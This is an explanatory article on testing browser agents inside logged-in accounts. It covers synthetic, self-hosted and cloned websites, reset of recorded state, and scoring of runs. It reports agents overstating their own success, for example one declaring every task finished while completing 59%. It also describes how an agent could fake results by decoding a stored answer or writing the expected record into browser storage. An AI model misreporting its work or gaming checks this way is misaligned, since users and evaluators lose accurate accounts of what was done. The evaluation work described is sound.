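# Evaluating browser agents on logged-in accounts: synthetic sites, cloned sites, recorded state and irreversible actions

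## Why tasks on logged-in accounts are hard to test

A browser agent is an AI model that operates a web browser on a person's behalf, reading pages, clicking, typing and navigating until it finishes the task or gives up. Some tasks, such as comparing prices, need no account. Others happen inside accounts the person has logged into, where the agent may send mail, place orders or delete records. To test an agent, an evaluator gives it tasks and decides after each run whether it succeeded. This is fairly easy when the task is to find a fact on a public page. It is much harder inside an account, because the outcome is often recorded on a company's server, the account changes with every run, and nobody can take back a sent message.

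The example from here on is the request "cancel my gym membership and keep my locker rental". After an agent attempts it, the tester has to check whether the membership ended and whether the locker rental is still active, and then needs an active membership again for the second run.

### The agent loop and the login session

A browser agent works in a loop. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes this loop for an agent that browses live sites. At step t, the model M receives a context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ, I), where I is the user's instruction, each o is an observation of the page and each a is an earlier action. The model returns the next action, aₜ = M(cₜ). The browser carries it out, and the resulting page becomes the observation oₜ₊₁. The loop ends when the model issues a closing action or reaches a step limit, which was 15 in the *WebVoyager* experiments. A trajectory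 is the record of what the agent saw and did at each step of one run.

The harness is the software around the model that shows it pages, carries out its actions and sets its limits. He and colleagues' harness supplied screenshots with numbered boxes around the clickable elements, and kept only the three most recent observations. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) used a different design in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, a benchmark of 519 tasks on seven self-hosted sites. Their main harness turns each page into a text list in which every button and link has a short identifier, and the model clicks an element by naming its identifier. When the researchers gave three of the same models only screenshots and had them point to screen coordinates, pass rates on the unmodified sites fell by 21 to 51 percentage points, so a score depends on the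 harness as well as the model.

A login session lets a browsing agent act for a particular person. HTTP, the protocol browsers use to request pages, is mostly stateless, so a server needs a way to connect one request with the next, usually a cookie. *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2025), the current specification, explains that the server sends the browser a short string, such as a session identifier, and the browser returns it with later requests. The internet's standards body has approved the specification as a Proposed Standard (IETF, *Protocol Action*). Once the member has logged in to the gym's site, the agent's clicks in that browser send the same identifier as the member's clicks. The cookie contains nothing else about who is at the keyboard, so the server treats all the clicks as the member's.

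At least one American court has taken a similar view of who is acting. In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, left in place a ruling that lets the AI company Perplexity shop on Amazon for its users, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. According to Rijo's summary in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026), the court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent.

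### Verifiable, repeatable, reversible

How hard a task is to test depends on three properties. A task is verifiable if the evaluator can get enough evidence to tell whether it succeeded. It is repeatable if the evaluator can run it again from the same starting state. It is reversible if the evaluator can fully undo its effects. The table sorts six everyday tasks by these properties, assuming the evaluator uses a real account and has no access to the company's server.

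| Task | Verifiable? | Repeatable? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a price | Yes, if the harness saves the page the agent saw | Not reliably: the price may change between runs | Yes: there is nothing to undo |
| Adding an item to a cart | Yes: the cart page lists it | Mostly: the evaluator can empty the cart, but stock and prices move | Yes |
| Booking a refundable table | Partly: a confirmation arrives, but the restaurant's own book is out of view | No: the slot may be gone | Partly: the deposit comes back, but the restaurant may have turned other guests away |
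| Sending an email | Yes: the sent folder holds the text | Partly: the same text can go out again, to someone who has already had it | No |
| Cancelling a subscription | Partly: the account page changes at once, the billing only later | No: each run needs an active subscription | Often not: the old price or plan may no longer exist |
| Deleting a file with a recycle bin | Yes: the file appears in the bin | Yes: the evaluator restores it and starts again | Yes, until the bin empties |

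The columns vary separately, so a single scale from easy to hard would not capture these differences. A sent email is easy to verify but impossible to recall. Reading a price does no harm, though the correct answer can change from one day to the next. A contact form that always displays the same thank-you page makes the test repeatable, but the evaluator may never learn whether anyone received the message.

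Evaluators can't verify results on real accounts, mainly because the server's data is private. When an agent tries to cancel a gym membership, for example, the evaluator can see the site's pages but not the gym's database. "We have received your request" could mean that the membership has ended or that staff will call to try to keep the member. Yin and colleagues ran their own servers, so they could measure how much misleading confirmations matter. In some of their tests, the site returned a response that looked successful but left its data unchanged. Six agents failed 70% of these 504 runs. This rate doesn't estimate how often agents fail on real sites, because the researchers planted the false confirmations and stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested. But an evaluator who relied on the confirmation page or the agent's closing message could have marked many of those failures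 as successes.

Access to the underlying records seems to help benchmarks score runs correctly, but it does not prevent every error. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, and judged 15.3% of those verdicts wrong. They found no wrong verdicts among 24 runs from WorkArena, which checks the records of a business application directly. Among 23 runs from AssistantBench, which compares an answer from the open web with a reference answer, five verdicts were wrong, all because the task had broken (one agent met a search-engine error and then a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots). OSWorld, which checks a desktop computer's final state, rejected valid solutions in eight of 57 runs. The samples are small, and the audit covered only recorded failures, so it does not measure how often a benchmark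 passes a run that should have failed.

Tests are not repeatable for two reasons, one involving the site and the other the account. Sites change over time. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) sampled 650 tasks from a dataset published in 2023 and found that 47% were invalid or had an outdated reference solution. What a site displays can also depend on where and when the test is run. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) give the example of the sports site ESPN, which may show or hide whole sports on its homepage depending on the visitor's location.

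An account's history also affects the test. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) points out that two people on the same site can have different experiences because of their roles, permissions and past activity. Each test run adds to that activity. In the gym example, one successful run leaves no membership to cancel, and rejoining would create a new contract, perhaps at a new price and without the locker. Hosting the site oneself makes the account's history easier to control but does not automatically remove the problem. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) found at least one task on self-hosted sites with signs that the previous run had left something behind.

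Reversing the agent's actions fails because they affect other people. The evaluator might persuade the gym to reinstate the membership, but if the agent also gave up the user's locker, the gym may already have rented it to the next person on the waiting list, who has not agreed to be part of the test. Restoring the user's account does not undo that rental.

### What a task consists of

A test task has four parts: a goal, which is the instruction the agent receives; a starting state s₀, which is everything in the site's database when the run begins; a set of permitted changes C; and a success condition. If s′ is the state when the run ends, Δ is the list of records created, updated or deleted between s₀ and s′. The run succeeds if Δ includes every change in P, the set of changes the goal requires, and no changes outside C. A change outside C is a side effect, meaning the agent did something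 the user did not ask for.

For the gym request, s₀ contains an active membership, an active locker rental, a payment card and contact details. P contains only the change of the membership's status to cancelled. C contains that change and anything the site does on its own during an ordinary visit, such as recording the time of the last login. An agent that cancels both the membership and the locker meets P but still fails. So does an agent that cancels correctly but along the way accepts a "pause instead" offer that alters the payment plan. If the gym ends every locker rental along with the membership, no sequence of clicks can satisfy the request, and the evaluator has to decide in advance what counts as success, presumably that the agent stops and tells the member.

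This definition is close to the one Yin and colleagues use. They call the required changes "positive obligations" and, in place of a permitted set, list "invariants", data the agent must leave alone. A list of invariants does not penalize side effects that nobody thought to list, while a permitted set can fail a good run over a harmless change that nobody thought to allow. Their score is the weighted share of obligations met, minus a penalty for each broken invariant, limited to between 0 and 1. If the task is to mark five unread invoice emails as read, an agent that marks four earns partial credit but does not pass. An agent that does nothing earns zero, since leaving protected data alone earns no credit.

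Under this definition, any route to the right end state counts as success, whatever the agent clicks. That is usually an advantage, but some requirements concern the route. For example, the gym's records don't show whether the agent asked the member before pressing the last button. To test such a requirement, the success condition must also cover the trajectory. Zhou and colleagues' formulation allows this because their reward function takes the whole sequence of actions and states as input.

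In these terms, verifying a run means learning enough about Δ, repeating it means recreating s₀, and reversing it means undoing Δ and its effects outside the database. An evaluator can recreate s₀ without undoing anything. For example, ten identical fresh accounts allow ten runs of the email task from the same start, but the ten messages will still have been delivered.

### Four environments and two kinds of validity

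Evaluators have four main ways around these difficulties. They can invent a synthetic site or use a comparable site, meaning a working site of the same kind as the target, such as a self-hosted shop. They can build a cloned site, a working copy of one particular website, as *WebHarbor* (2026) does for 153 websites. They can replay or restore a site or an account from recorded state, meaning saved network traffic, pages or databases. Or they can run the agent on the live site and block the one network request that would commit the action, as *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does.

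Each choice affects construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for this problem. To test WebVoyager, a benchmark for browser agents, Xue and colleagues built a crude agent that typed a query into Google, opened a result and looked for the answer, without using the website any further. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 tasks, so a good part of a WebVoyager score may reflect skill at searching. The wording of a task can also weaken validity. Akkil and colleagues found an instruction to "book" a hotel near the Louvre where the intended task was only to find one. A high score on such tasks would be little evidence that an agent can make a reservation.

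External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test, here on real accounts. A test on a purpose-built gym site might measure cancellation well but leave out the three screens of discount offers that a real gym shows before letting a member cancel. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a benchmark on self-hosted sites, acknowledges that it omits several such features, including session-dependent state, personalized recommendations and connections to third-party services. External validity is the more worrying question for anyone who tests on a substitute site, because all of these features are common inside accounts.

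### From saved pages to live sites

Researchers have alternated between controlled tests and realistic ones. *World of Bits* (Shi et al., 2017) saved the network traffic of real websites to make offline approximations that others could reproduce. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,350 tasks on 137 real sites, with snapshots of each page along a human demonstrator's route. The agent had to predict the demonstrator's next action and could not explore, so a valid alternative route counted as an error. WebArena, released a month later, replaced snapshots with working self-hosted sites, including a shop, a forum and a code repository. Its scripts reset the sites to a fixed state, and its checks could read their databases. The best agent at the time completed 14.41% of the 812 tasks, compared with 78.24% for people. In 2024, WebVoyager and *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web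 Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues) tested agents on live websites.

These early live tests mostly asked agents to look things up. Zheng and colleagues used only tasks without a login, to comply with sites' user agreements, and watched the runs so they could stop an agent from placing an order or changing a profile. Another team, He and colleagues, left out sites that required a login or a CAPTCHA, citing technical limitations. AssistantBench, another live benchmark, accepted only questions whose answers do not change over time, which made automatic grading possible. A lookup needs no account and leaves nothing to undo, and the answer is usually visible in the trajectory, where a person or a model judge (an AI model that decides success by reading the trajectory) can check it. Even so, He and colleagues could assign a stable reference answer to only 22.3% of their tasks. Tasks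 such as cancelling a gym membership lack these advantages, and live-web benchmarks largely avoided them until 2026.

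## Building synthetic sites and using comparable ones

An evaluator who runs the gym's website can cancel the same membership a hundred times without harming anyone. Before the first run, the evaluator seeds the database with the records that make up the starting state s₀. After each run, a script replaces the changed database with the saved copy, so the next agent starts from the same state. The evaluator can also compare the database before and after the run to get all of Δ, including changes that no page displays.

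In return, the evaluator has to either build a synthetic version of the gym's site and decide how it behaves, or use the behaviour of a comparable site. The score depends on which behaviour the evaluator chooses.

### A website as a finite state machine

In *AutoWebWorld*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe everything a site can do as a finite state machine before anyone builds the site. The machine has a finite set of states S, a starting state s₀, a set of actions A, and a rule T that gives the next state for each state and action. For a test, the evaluator also marks some states as goals.

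Each state is a pair s = (p, σ), where p is the current page and σ lists the values of the variables that matter, such as whether the locker rental is active. Every action has a precondition and an effect. If the precondition holds, T(s, a) is the state that the effect produces; otherwise, T(s, a) = s.

Here is a small state machine for cancelling the gym membership and keeping the locker. The membership and the locker rental both stay active until the agent reaches the DONE page.

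```
ACCOUNT
  │
  │ "Cancel membership"
  ▼
OFFER ───────────────── "Pause instead" ──► DONE: paused, locker active      wrong
  │
  │ "No thanks"
  ▼
CONFIRM, box ticked ─── "Confirm" ────────► DONE: cancelled, locker ended    wrong
  │
  │ untick "End my locker rental too"
  ▼
CONFIRM, box unticked ─ "Confirm" ────────► DONE: cancelled, locker active   GOAL
```

All three routes end on the same page, so they would all pass AutoWebWorld's simplest success test, which is whether the agent has reached a designated final page. The format also allows conditions on variables, so the goal should be "membership cancelled and locker active". A variable keeps its value from one page to the next only if both pages declare it, so the designer has to declare the locker's status on every page along the way.

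Language models do most of the construction. One model drafts the machine from a theme, such as an email service. Another checks the draft against fixed rules. For example, every success page must be reachable from the start, and an action may change only the variables it lists. A third model repairs whatever failed, and the cycle repeats until the draft passes. Coding agents then turn the machine into web pages. They give each button an identifier that also appears in the machine, so a program can find the button for any action.

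Next, a breadth-first search tries every available action from s₀, then every action from the resulting states, and so on, skipping states it has already visited. The first path it finds to a given goal state is therefore a shortest one, which in the gym machine takes four actions. A program then replays each path in a browser and discards it if any step fails, since the coding agents may have left out a button that exists in the machine. Finally, another model writes a user's request to fit each remaining path.

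Wu and colleagues produced 29 sites and 11,663 working paths this way, with the paths averaging 21.9 steps. Designing and building the sites cost about $109 in model fees, or less than $4 per site. The researchers wanted the paths mainly for training agents, but also used 25 as test tasks. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model, solved five (20%) and Claude 4 Sonnet solved four (16%), but 25 tasks are too few to rank the two models.

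The replay step shows that the correct route works, but it barely tests the wrong ones. No replay presses "Pause instead" unless that button is on the path to some goal. An evaluator can test the wrong routes with little extra work by running the same search for each wrong ending and replaying those paths too.

### Planning, generating, refining and validating

*WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a task and builds a site around it. In its worked example, the user wants to book a wedding venue for 80 guests in May 2026, preferably on a Saturday, on a date when the price is low and the white roses are in bloom.

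A planning agent designs the task in two passes. One model drafts it with settings that favour variety, then another checks the logic and rewrites much of the draft. In the wedding task, the second pass added a 10% service fee and the preference for a Saturday. The plan also includes ratings from 1 to 3 for seven kinds of difficulty, including the risk of an irreversible action.

A generating agent then builds the site, modeling its layout and content on real websites. The site is static, meaning it is a set of files that runs in the browser without a server. It saves bookings in local storage, a small store of data that the browser keeps for each website.

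A refining agent repairs the site and adds clutter. The wedding site grew from eight pages to 18. The agent added a cookie banner that appears after one second and a promotional pop-up that appears after a random delay of five to 15 seconds. Its rules also call for simulated network delays. Some changes make the test fairer, such as replacing browser alert boxes, which can freeze an automated browser, with error messages on the page.

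Finally, a validating agent follows the planned solution in a real browser and has at most 50 steps to reach the right result. On the wedding site it needed 24. Partway through, the booking form misread the date and priced the venue at $0, and the agent had to go back and re-enter the date. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 (74.1%) passed this check. On a sample of 210 tasks, the pass rate was 51.4% when the researchers left out both the second planning pass and the refining agent.

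The random pop-up makes the site more realistic but somewhat less repeatable, because it may cover the booking form in one run and the home page in the next. Tying the pop-up to a particular page instead of a timer would keep the interruption and make it the same for every agent.

WebForge has two larger limits for tests on accounts. First, only 13 of its 934 tasks contain an irreversible action without an obvious warning. Yuan and colleagues explain that such actions are rare on real sites, and their method lets an evaluator ask for more of them. The second limit, the lack of a server, is harder to get around. A static site cannot properly represent records that persist between sessions or changes that other users make at the same time, so it would be poorly suited to testing a cancellation that gym staff must approve the next day.

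### Borrowing a working site

An evaluator can install open-source shop, forum or code-hosting software that real organisations use, rather than invent a site. Zhou and colleagues did this for WebArena in 2023. They sorted about 200 examples from their own browsing histories into categories, chose the four most prominent, and set up one site for each. The AI Alliance's registry entry for *WebArena Verified* lists Magento for the shop and its administration pages, Postmill for the Reddit-like forum, and GitLab's community edition for the code host. They filled the sites with data sampled from their real counterparts and packaged them in Docker containers, which are bundles of software and data that a computer can start afresh. One of the 812 tasks is to delete a scammer's reviews, which a tester can repeat as often as necessary.

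WebArena's sites have lasted better than its tasks. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 20% of WebArena tasks have ambiguous instructions or annotation errors. One task told the agent to buy the highest-rated product in a category for under $20. The reference answer was that this was impossible, because the shop cannot sort by rating and the category is too large. An agent that found and bought a product with a 100% rating was therefore marked as failing.

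WebArena-Verified is the corrected version and the one to use now. Its developers kept the sites but reviewed all 812 tasks, their reference answers and the programs that score them. The paper *WebArena Verified* reports that the revised scoring checks the site's stored data when a task changes something, and that it reduced wrongly failed runs by about 11% for the one agent tested. The agent must also report the type of task it performed and the outcome, using fixed categories. In an example from the documentation for ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, an agent that opens the right page but never retrieves the data the user wanted passes the original check but fails the new one. The harness also saves each run's network traffic, so an evaluator can rescore old runs without starting the sites again. The harder subset has 258 tasks in the documentation but 137 in the paper, so anyone comparing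 results on it should note which version each result comes from.

Self-hosted sites still depend on some outside files. *Web$hell* (2026) covers only 789 of the 812 tasks because the copy of Wikipedia that the other 23 need was no longer available to download. An evaluator who plans to repeat a test next year should archive every container and data file now.

Vendors' demo and sandbox accounts are another kind of comparable site. They run the company's own software with invented records and no real customers. WorkArena, the business-software benchmark mentioned earlier, is similar in that it runs on a remotely hosted instance of the ServiceNow platform, according to TinyFish's *What WorkArena's Task Design Makes Visible*. A sandbox has the vendor's real menus and often its real rules, which few invented sites can match. But the vendor can update the software between runs, and the evaluator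 may be unable to restore the whole database. Before relying on a sandbox, the evaluator should check that a script can recreate the starting records, that no real messages or payments go out, and that the vendor's terms allow automated use.

### What carries over from a comparable site

The closer a comparable site is to the target, the more you can learn from it. A company that runs its own GitLab server can learn a lot from WebArena's GitLab, because the software is nearly the same. If the gym manages its members with off-the-shelf software, a demo account for that software would be a good substitute, and a much better one than WebArena's shop.

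An agent that does well in the shop has shown that it can log in, find an old order, fill in a form and notice an error message, which are skills the gym's site also requires. But the gym may put cancellation under "Billing" and call it "ending your plan", so success with the shop's menus is little evidence that the agent will find the gym's cancellation page.

The rules differ as well, and mistakes about them can be more serious. A shop order either can or cannot be cancelled, while a gym may require 30 days' notice, charge a fee before a certain date, or end the locker rental along with the membership. An agent could use every menu correctly and still choose a date that leaves the member paying for another month. The evaluator can build some of these rules into the comparable site. For the rest, a narrower claim is safer, such as "the agent can find and cancel an order in a Magento shop".

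*WebArena-Pro* has 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications with different interfaces, workflows and ways of organising data. The best agent in its experiments, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 37.0% of the tasks within 50 steps. A good result across 20 applications is better evidence of general skill than a good result on four, although the gym may not resemble any of the 20.

### Faults of built sites and their remedies

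Sites built for a test tend to have faults that real sites do not, and most of these faults make the test too easy.

Often the only buttons that work are the ones the task needs. In WebForge's first version of the wedding site, the links to the blog and the contact page did nothing, and only one of the five venues in the search results had a details page. An agent could find the right venue by clicking until something happened. The refining agent linked the other four venues to a page reading "Content Unavailable", which removes the dead links but still reveals the right venue. It is better to give every venue a full page and let the agent book the wrong one. On the gym site, "pause", "change plan" and "end locker rental" should all work and change the database. A simple program that clicks every button and lists those with no effect will find most of the gaps.

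The data are also too tidy. One AutoWebWorld site, for a medical service, lists 20 doctors, each with a single specialty, a rating and a next free appointment. Real accounts contain duplicates, expired records and years of history. Site builders can remedy this by importing real data, as Zhou and colleagues did, or by adding specific sources of confusion. For example, the gym member could have an expired membership from 2023 next to the active one, and a second locker that belongs to a family member.

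If a designer works backwards from the correct solution, the site may contain no tempting mistakes. For example, an agent cannot wrongly accept a "pause instead" offer if the site doesn't have one. The designer should list the likely mistakes for each task and build a complete route to each one. WebForge's wedding site does this well. A booking with the wrong catering goes through and produces a normal-looking confirmation code, but the code differs from the correct one, so the evaluator can identify which mistake the agent made.

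The last fault is that answers can leak through the page's files or the browser's storage. WebForge stores the correct confirmation code in Base64 in a file that the browser can download. Yuan and colleagues call this encryption, but Base64 has no key, so any agent that can open the file and run a line of code can decode it. The agent could then report the right code without booking anything.

The evaluator can fix this by keeping the answers and the scoring program on a server the agent cannot reach, and by creating the confirmation code only after a correct booking. Success should also depend on the booking record, since faking a booking is harder than stealing a code. The evaluator can look for remaining leaks by running an agent that may read the page's files and storage but may not click anything, since any task this agent solves has a leak.

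### Changing one thing at a time

An evaluator who controls the site can change one feature, keep the task the same and measure how the score changes. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *StressWeb*, with 149 tasks on ten synthetic sites. They wrote the tasks first, had agents build sites to support them, and then checked the sites by hand. Eight models attempted every task in a clean setting and in six altered ones. A script checked several milestones in each task, and the table gives the average share of milestones that the models reached.

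| Setting | What the researchers changed | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 54.3% |
| Code noise | Hidden, decoy or broken-up elements in the page's code | 49.8% |
| Failed actions | Clicks and typing fail at random, with a probability of 0.35 | 46.1% |
| Layout changes | Text size, angle and position | 45.8% |
| Pop-ups | Windows that interrupt the task | 43.0% |
| Announced double-click | Some buttons need a double-click, and the page explains this | 31.3% |
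| Unannounced double-click | The same, without the explanation | 26.2% |

Graduate students passed every checkpoint in all seven settings, so the changes did not make the tasks impossible. The agents also became worse at recognising failure. In the worst case, an agent reported 5.3 times as many successes as it had achieved.

The largest drop comes from the least realistic change, since few websites need a double-click. The drops of roughly four to 11 points in the other settings are probably a better guide to how ordinary irregularities affect scores. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The design is worth copying because every setting uses the same tasks, so the difference in scores measures the effect of the change. Evaluators who already use a comparable site can do something similar with the tool that Kara and colleagues describe in *WAREX*. It simulates common website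 failures in the network traffic, and it significantly lowered success rates on WebArena.

Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026) make smaller and more realistic changes in *WebPageBench*. They built six mock sites, including a hotel search and a rail ticket office, and wrote 65 tasks by hand. They then made 87 variants of 25 of these tasks, and 82 of the variants change exactly one thing, such as how the user picks a date. In one version of a rail task, the agent clicks a day in a pop-up calendar, and in another it types the date into a field. The request and the success conditions stay the same.

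The same conditions work for both versions because every version of a control sends the same event to a log on the server. The page sends an event when the agent chooses a date, adds an item to the basket or pays, and includes details such as the item and the quantity. Tasks have 3.4 conditions on average, and a run succeeds if the log meets all of them.

The log also shows how far to trust an agent's own report. In the OpenManus harness, GPT-5.6 Luna declared all 152 tasks finished, but according to the log it had completed only 59% of them. In the OpenHands harness, the same model declared 63.8% finished and had completed 62.5%. Some agents completed tasks without saying so. These are single runs, but the difference between the two harnesses is large enough to suggest that overclaiming depends on the harness as well as the model.

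Emelyanov and colleagues have not yet published separate scores for the original tasks and their variants, so we can't tell from their results how much a different date picker matters. Their success conditions list events that must occur but, as described, do not penalise extra ones. On a gym site with the same kind of log, an agent would pass a task that required only cancelling the membership even if it also ended the locker rental. Evaluators who borrow this design should keep the event log, which records the agent's steps, and also compare the database before and after the run to catch side effects.

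## Cloning real websites

To learn how an agent would handle a particular gym's cancellation pages, an evaluator can clone that gym's website. The evaluator can then run as many tests as necessary on the copy, which is rarely possible on the original. *WebHarbor* reports that bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark on live websites, and that changes to the sites had made 22% of WebVoyager's tasks out of date.

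The builder of a cloned site, unlike the designer of a synthetic one, has to find out how the original behaves, usually using only a browser. They can copy what a logged-in user sees but have to infer the rest from what happens after each click.

### From the browser's view to a working copy

To clone a site, *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) first collects three kinds of evidence: the structure and appearance of each page, the resources it loads (such as images and fonts), and its behaviour. It records behaviour as a list of triples (oₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁), where oₜ is the page before an action aₜ and oₜ₊₁ is the page after it. For the gym, one triple might be the account page, a click on "Cancel membership", and the discount offer that follows. A screenshot of the account page would not show the offer. One address can also have several states, so an open menu and a closed menu count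 as separate evidence.

A site like Amazon is too large to rebuild in full, so the builder has to decide which parts to copy. Xie and colleagues write a site contract, which lists the pages, workflows and checkable outcomes that the copy must reproduce. WebHarbor's contributors start from the tasks instead. Each task determines which pages the copy needs, which facts they must display, which actions must work and which changes must persist. Starting from the tasks takes less work for an evaluator with a few tasks in mind, but the copy, like many synthetic sites, may give the agent few opportunities to do the wrong thing.

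Coding agents then do most of the rebuilding. WebHarbor's agents write a server program in Python and store the site's records in SQLite, a single-file database. Their instructions require them to view the original in a real browser, because many modern pages add most of their content after loading, and a program that only downloads the page's file would miss it. Every visible filter, tab, form and sorting control must also do something.

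An empty account makes a poor test, so the builder seeds the copy with invented users. WebHarbor's instructions call for four, each with a known password and a history that suits the site, such as past orders, saved items, addresses and subscriptions. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's email replica as the inbox of an employee at a small IT firm, with project threads, recurring colleagues and calendar invitations that are consistent with one another. The gym member would need a start date, a locker contract and a few months of invoices whose amounts match both.

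Next, the coding agent attempts each task through the visible interface until it reaches something the copy can't do. It adds the missing page, form or record, resets the site and runs the whole task again. Once every task works, WebHarbor makes the tasks harder to solve by accident. A natural search must return at least six items. For each task, the site must also contain at least five near misses, which look right but fail exactly one of the user's conditions.

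Finally, the builder tests that restarting keeps changes and resetting undoes them. If an agent cancels the gym membership and the server restarts, the membership should still be cancelled. After a reset it should be active again, with the locker rental as it was. WebHarbor's process compares the database file after a reset with the saved original, byte for byte. This is stricter than comparing records, since a seeding script that adds nothing can still alter the file if it writes an empty update. The check is also simple and detects any changed record.

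Even if the reset script appears to work, random data and the date can also differ between runs. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) found in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* that some of their resets did not preserve the random seeds used to fill the database, so the site's content no longer matched the stored answers. A gym site with a 30-day notice period will show a different end date each day the test runs, unless the builder fixes the clock.

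### Five projects compared

The five projects below all produce working copies, but they start from different material and rely on people to different degrees.

*REAL* (Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues, 2025), the oldest of these benchmarks, hosts replicas of 11 popular services, including Gmail, Airbnb and Uber, with 112 tasks. It fixes all prices, messages and dates, so every run starts from the same conditions, with the agent already logged in. The evaluator can delay the site's responses or force a particular failure, such as an error when the agent books a ride.

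REAL keeps each site's state in the browser's local storage and scores actions by comparing that storage before and after the run. Resetting a site is easy because visiting one address clears everything. But the harness can give an agent low-level control of the browser, including the ability to run its own code in the page. On a booking task, such an agent could write the expected record into storage without making the booking. An evaluator who copies this design should withhold that access or keep the state on a server.

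VeriEnv, a system built by Chae and colleagues, clones websites mainly from screenshots. A coding agent writes the site, its database and a small programming library that lets an evaluator query the records. The agent then browses its own copy, writes bug reports and fixes the bugs it finds. Two of the three coding agents that the researchers tried often stopped before the site worked.

Microsoft's six replicas, called FaraEnvs, are built from recordings of people using the target application. A coding agent turns the recordings into a specification and then a site, and people review the result, typically three to five times. The replicas cover email, calendars, media streaming, marketplaces, scheduling and the management of machine-learning experiments. Awadallah and colleagues chose depth over number because they found that shallow sites add little to an agent's training, even when they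 yield many runs. This argument about training applies at least as well to testing an agent on one person's account, where a convincing account history matters more than a large number of sites.

WebHarbor is the largest effort with systematic human review, and WebAnything is the most automated.

| Project | Main source for the copy | Sites | Tasks | Who checks the copy | Published cost or effort per site |
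|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL | Popular consumer sites | 11 | 112 | Its developers | – |
| VeriEnv | Screenshots | 149 | 7,400 | The coding agent; people checked a sample | 83.5 minutes and $3.60 on average |
| FaraEnvs | Recordings of human use | 6 | – | People | Usually 3–5 rounds of review |
| WebHarbor | Browser observation and target tasks | 153 | 3,518 | People | 2–3 rounds of review, 1–2 hours each |
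| WebAnything | Browser observation, with before-and-after states | 244 | 12,984 | A separate AI model | Median of $1.60 in recorded model fees |

The site counts are not directly comparable. Chae and colleagues report 149 sites but trained agents on only 97. In their analysis of failures, 39 of 136 candidate sites dropped out, mostly because a startup script was missing or the system could not generate tasks. All 244 of WebAnything's sites had a homepage that returned a response, but this is a weak test, since the homepages of its Cohere and United Airlines copies were blank. Xie and colleagues examined 113 of the sites further and found no confirmed problem in 70. They also kept construction records for 85 sites, of which 59 passed, 15 ran into barriers on the original site, six failed and five had no report.

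The prices also cover different things. WebAnything's median comes from 84 sites (the mean was $2.63) and omits some model calls and the cost of running browsers, so it is a lower bound. VeriEnv's $3.60 includes debugging and writing the tasks. WebHarbor's reviewers were volunteers who, at the stated rate, spent between two and six hours on each site, or roughly 300 to 900 hours in all. Model fees are therefore a small part of the cost of a clone that people have checked. An evaluator with one gym to copy would probably do better to spend money on a day of careful review than on a more expensive coding agent.

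WebHarbor has the best coverage of account tasks among the public collections. It used a model to classify its 3,518 tasks and reports that 1,117 (31.8%) require the agent to log in and 1,253 make a lasting change. WebHarbor's agents have to type the password themselves, unlike REAL's. Some tasks also test whether the agent can avoid unwanted changes. For example, on the copy of Carvana, a used-car shop, the agent must save a second car for comparison without cancelling the user's existing order.

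WebHarbor's 306 test tasks no longer separate the strongest models well. GPT-6 Astra passed 83% to 87% of them according to the scripted checks, depending on the harness. Evaluators comparing current frontier agents would need to write harder tasks, which the same sites can support.

### Looking right and working right

A clone can look much like the original site and still behave differently. Xie and colleagues measured appearance and behaviour separately when they compared their copies of five websites with WebHarbor's: Apple, the paper archive arXiv, Cambridge Dictionary, ESPN and Hugging Face's page of research papers. To compare appearance, three people looked at 14 saved pages from the original sites, each next to the two copies in random order, and agreed on which copy was closer. To compare behaviour, the researchers ran 30 planned tests of navigation, search, forms and saved changes,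 with the internet disconnected.

| Measure | WebAnything | WebHarbor |
|---|---|---|
| Pages judged closer to the original (2 of 14 tied) | 12 | 0 |
| Planned capabilities that were present | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Tests passed, of those that could run | 19 of 20 | 23 of 23 |
| Tests passed, of all those planned | 19 of 30 (63.3%) | 23 of 30 (76.7%) |

WebAnything's copies looked clearly closer to the original sites than WebHarbor's, but did worse on tests of behaviour. The visual result is more reliable. Two of the five sites had display faults in the saved originals, but with those sites excluded, an automated measure of image similarity still favoured WebAnything, by 0.81 to 0.69. The difference in behaviour rests on four tests, too few to establish that WebHarbor's copies generally work better.

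Most of the tests that did not pass could not run, because the copy lacked the function or something blocked the test. Counting only the tests that ran would give scores of 95% and 100% and make both sets of copies look nearly complete. Any report on a clone should therefore count missing functions as failures.

A website's appearance is easier to copy than its behaviour because the browser receives nearly everything that determines how the page looks. A coding agent can read the exact font, colour and position of a gym website's "End my locker rental too" checkbox from the page. But the agent has to write the code that makes the checkbox work, and a screenshot won't show whether that code is missing.

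Other projects found the same kind of gap. In WebHarbor's pilot of 26 sites, before the full human review, 13 had visual defects such as images that did not match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow interactions such as buttons that did nothing. Four graduate students who tried a sample of VeriEnv's sites rated their appearance 4.7 out of 5 on average, but search worked in only 81% of their checks and filters in 88%. If a task needs both search and a filter, a fault in either one can make the task impossible, and the agent's failure would then not reflect its ability.

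### Who should check the clone

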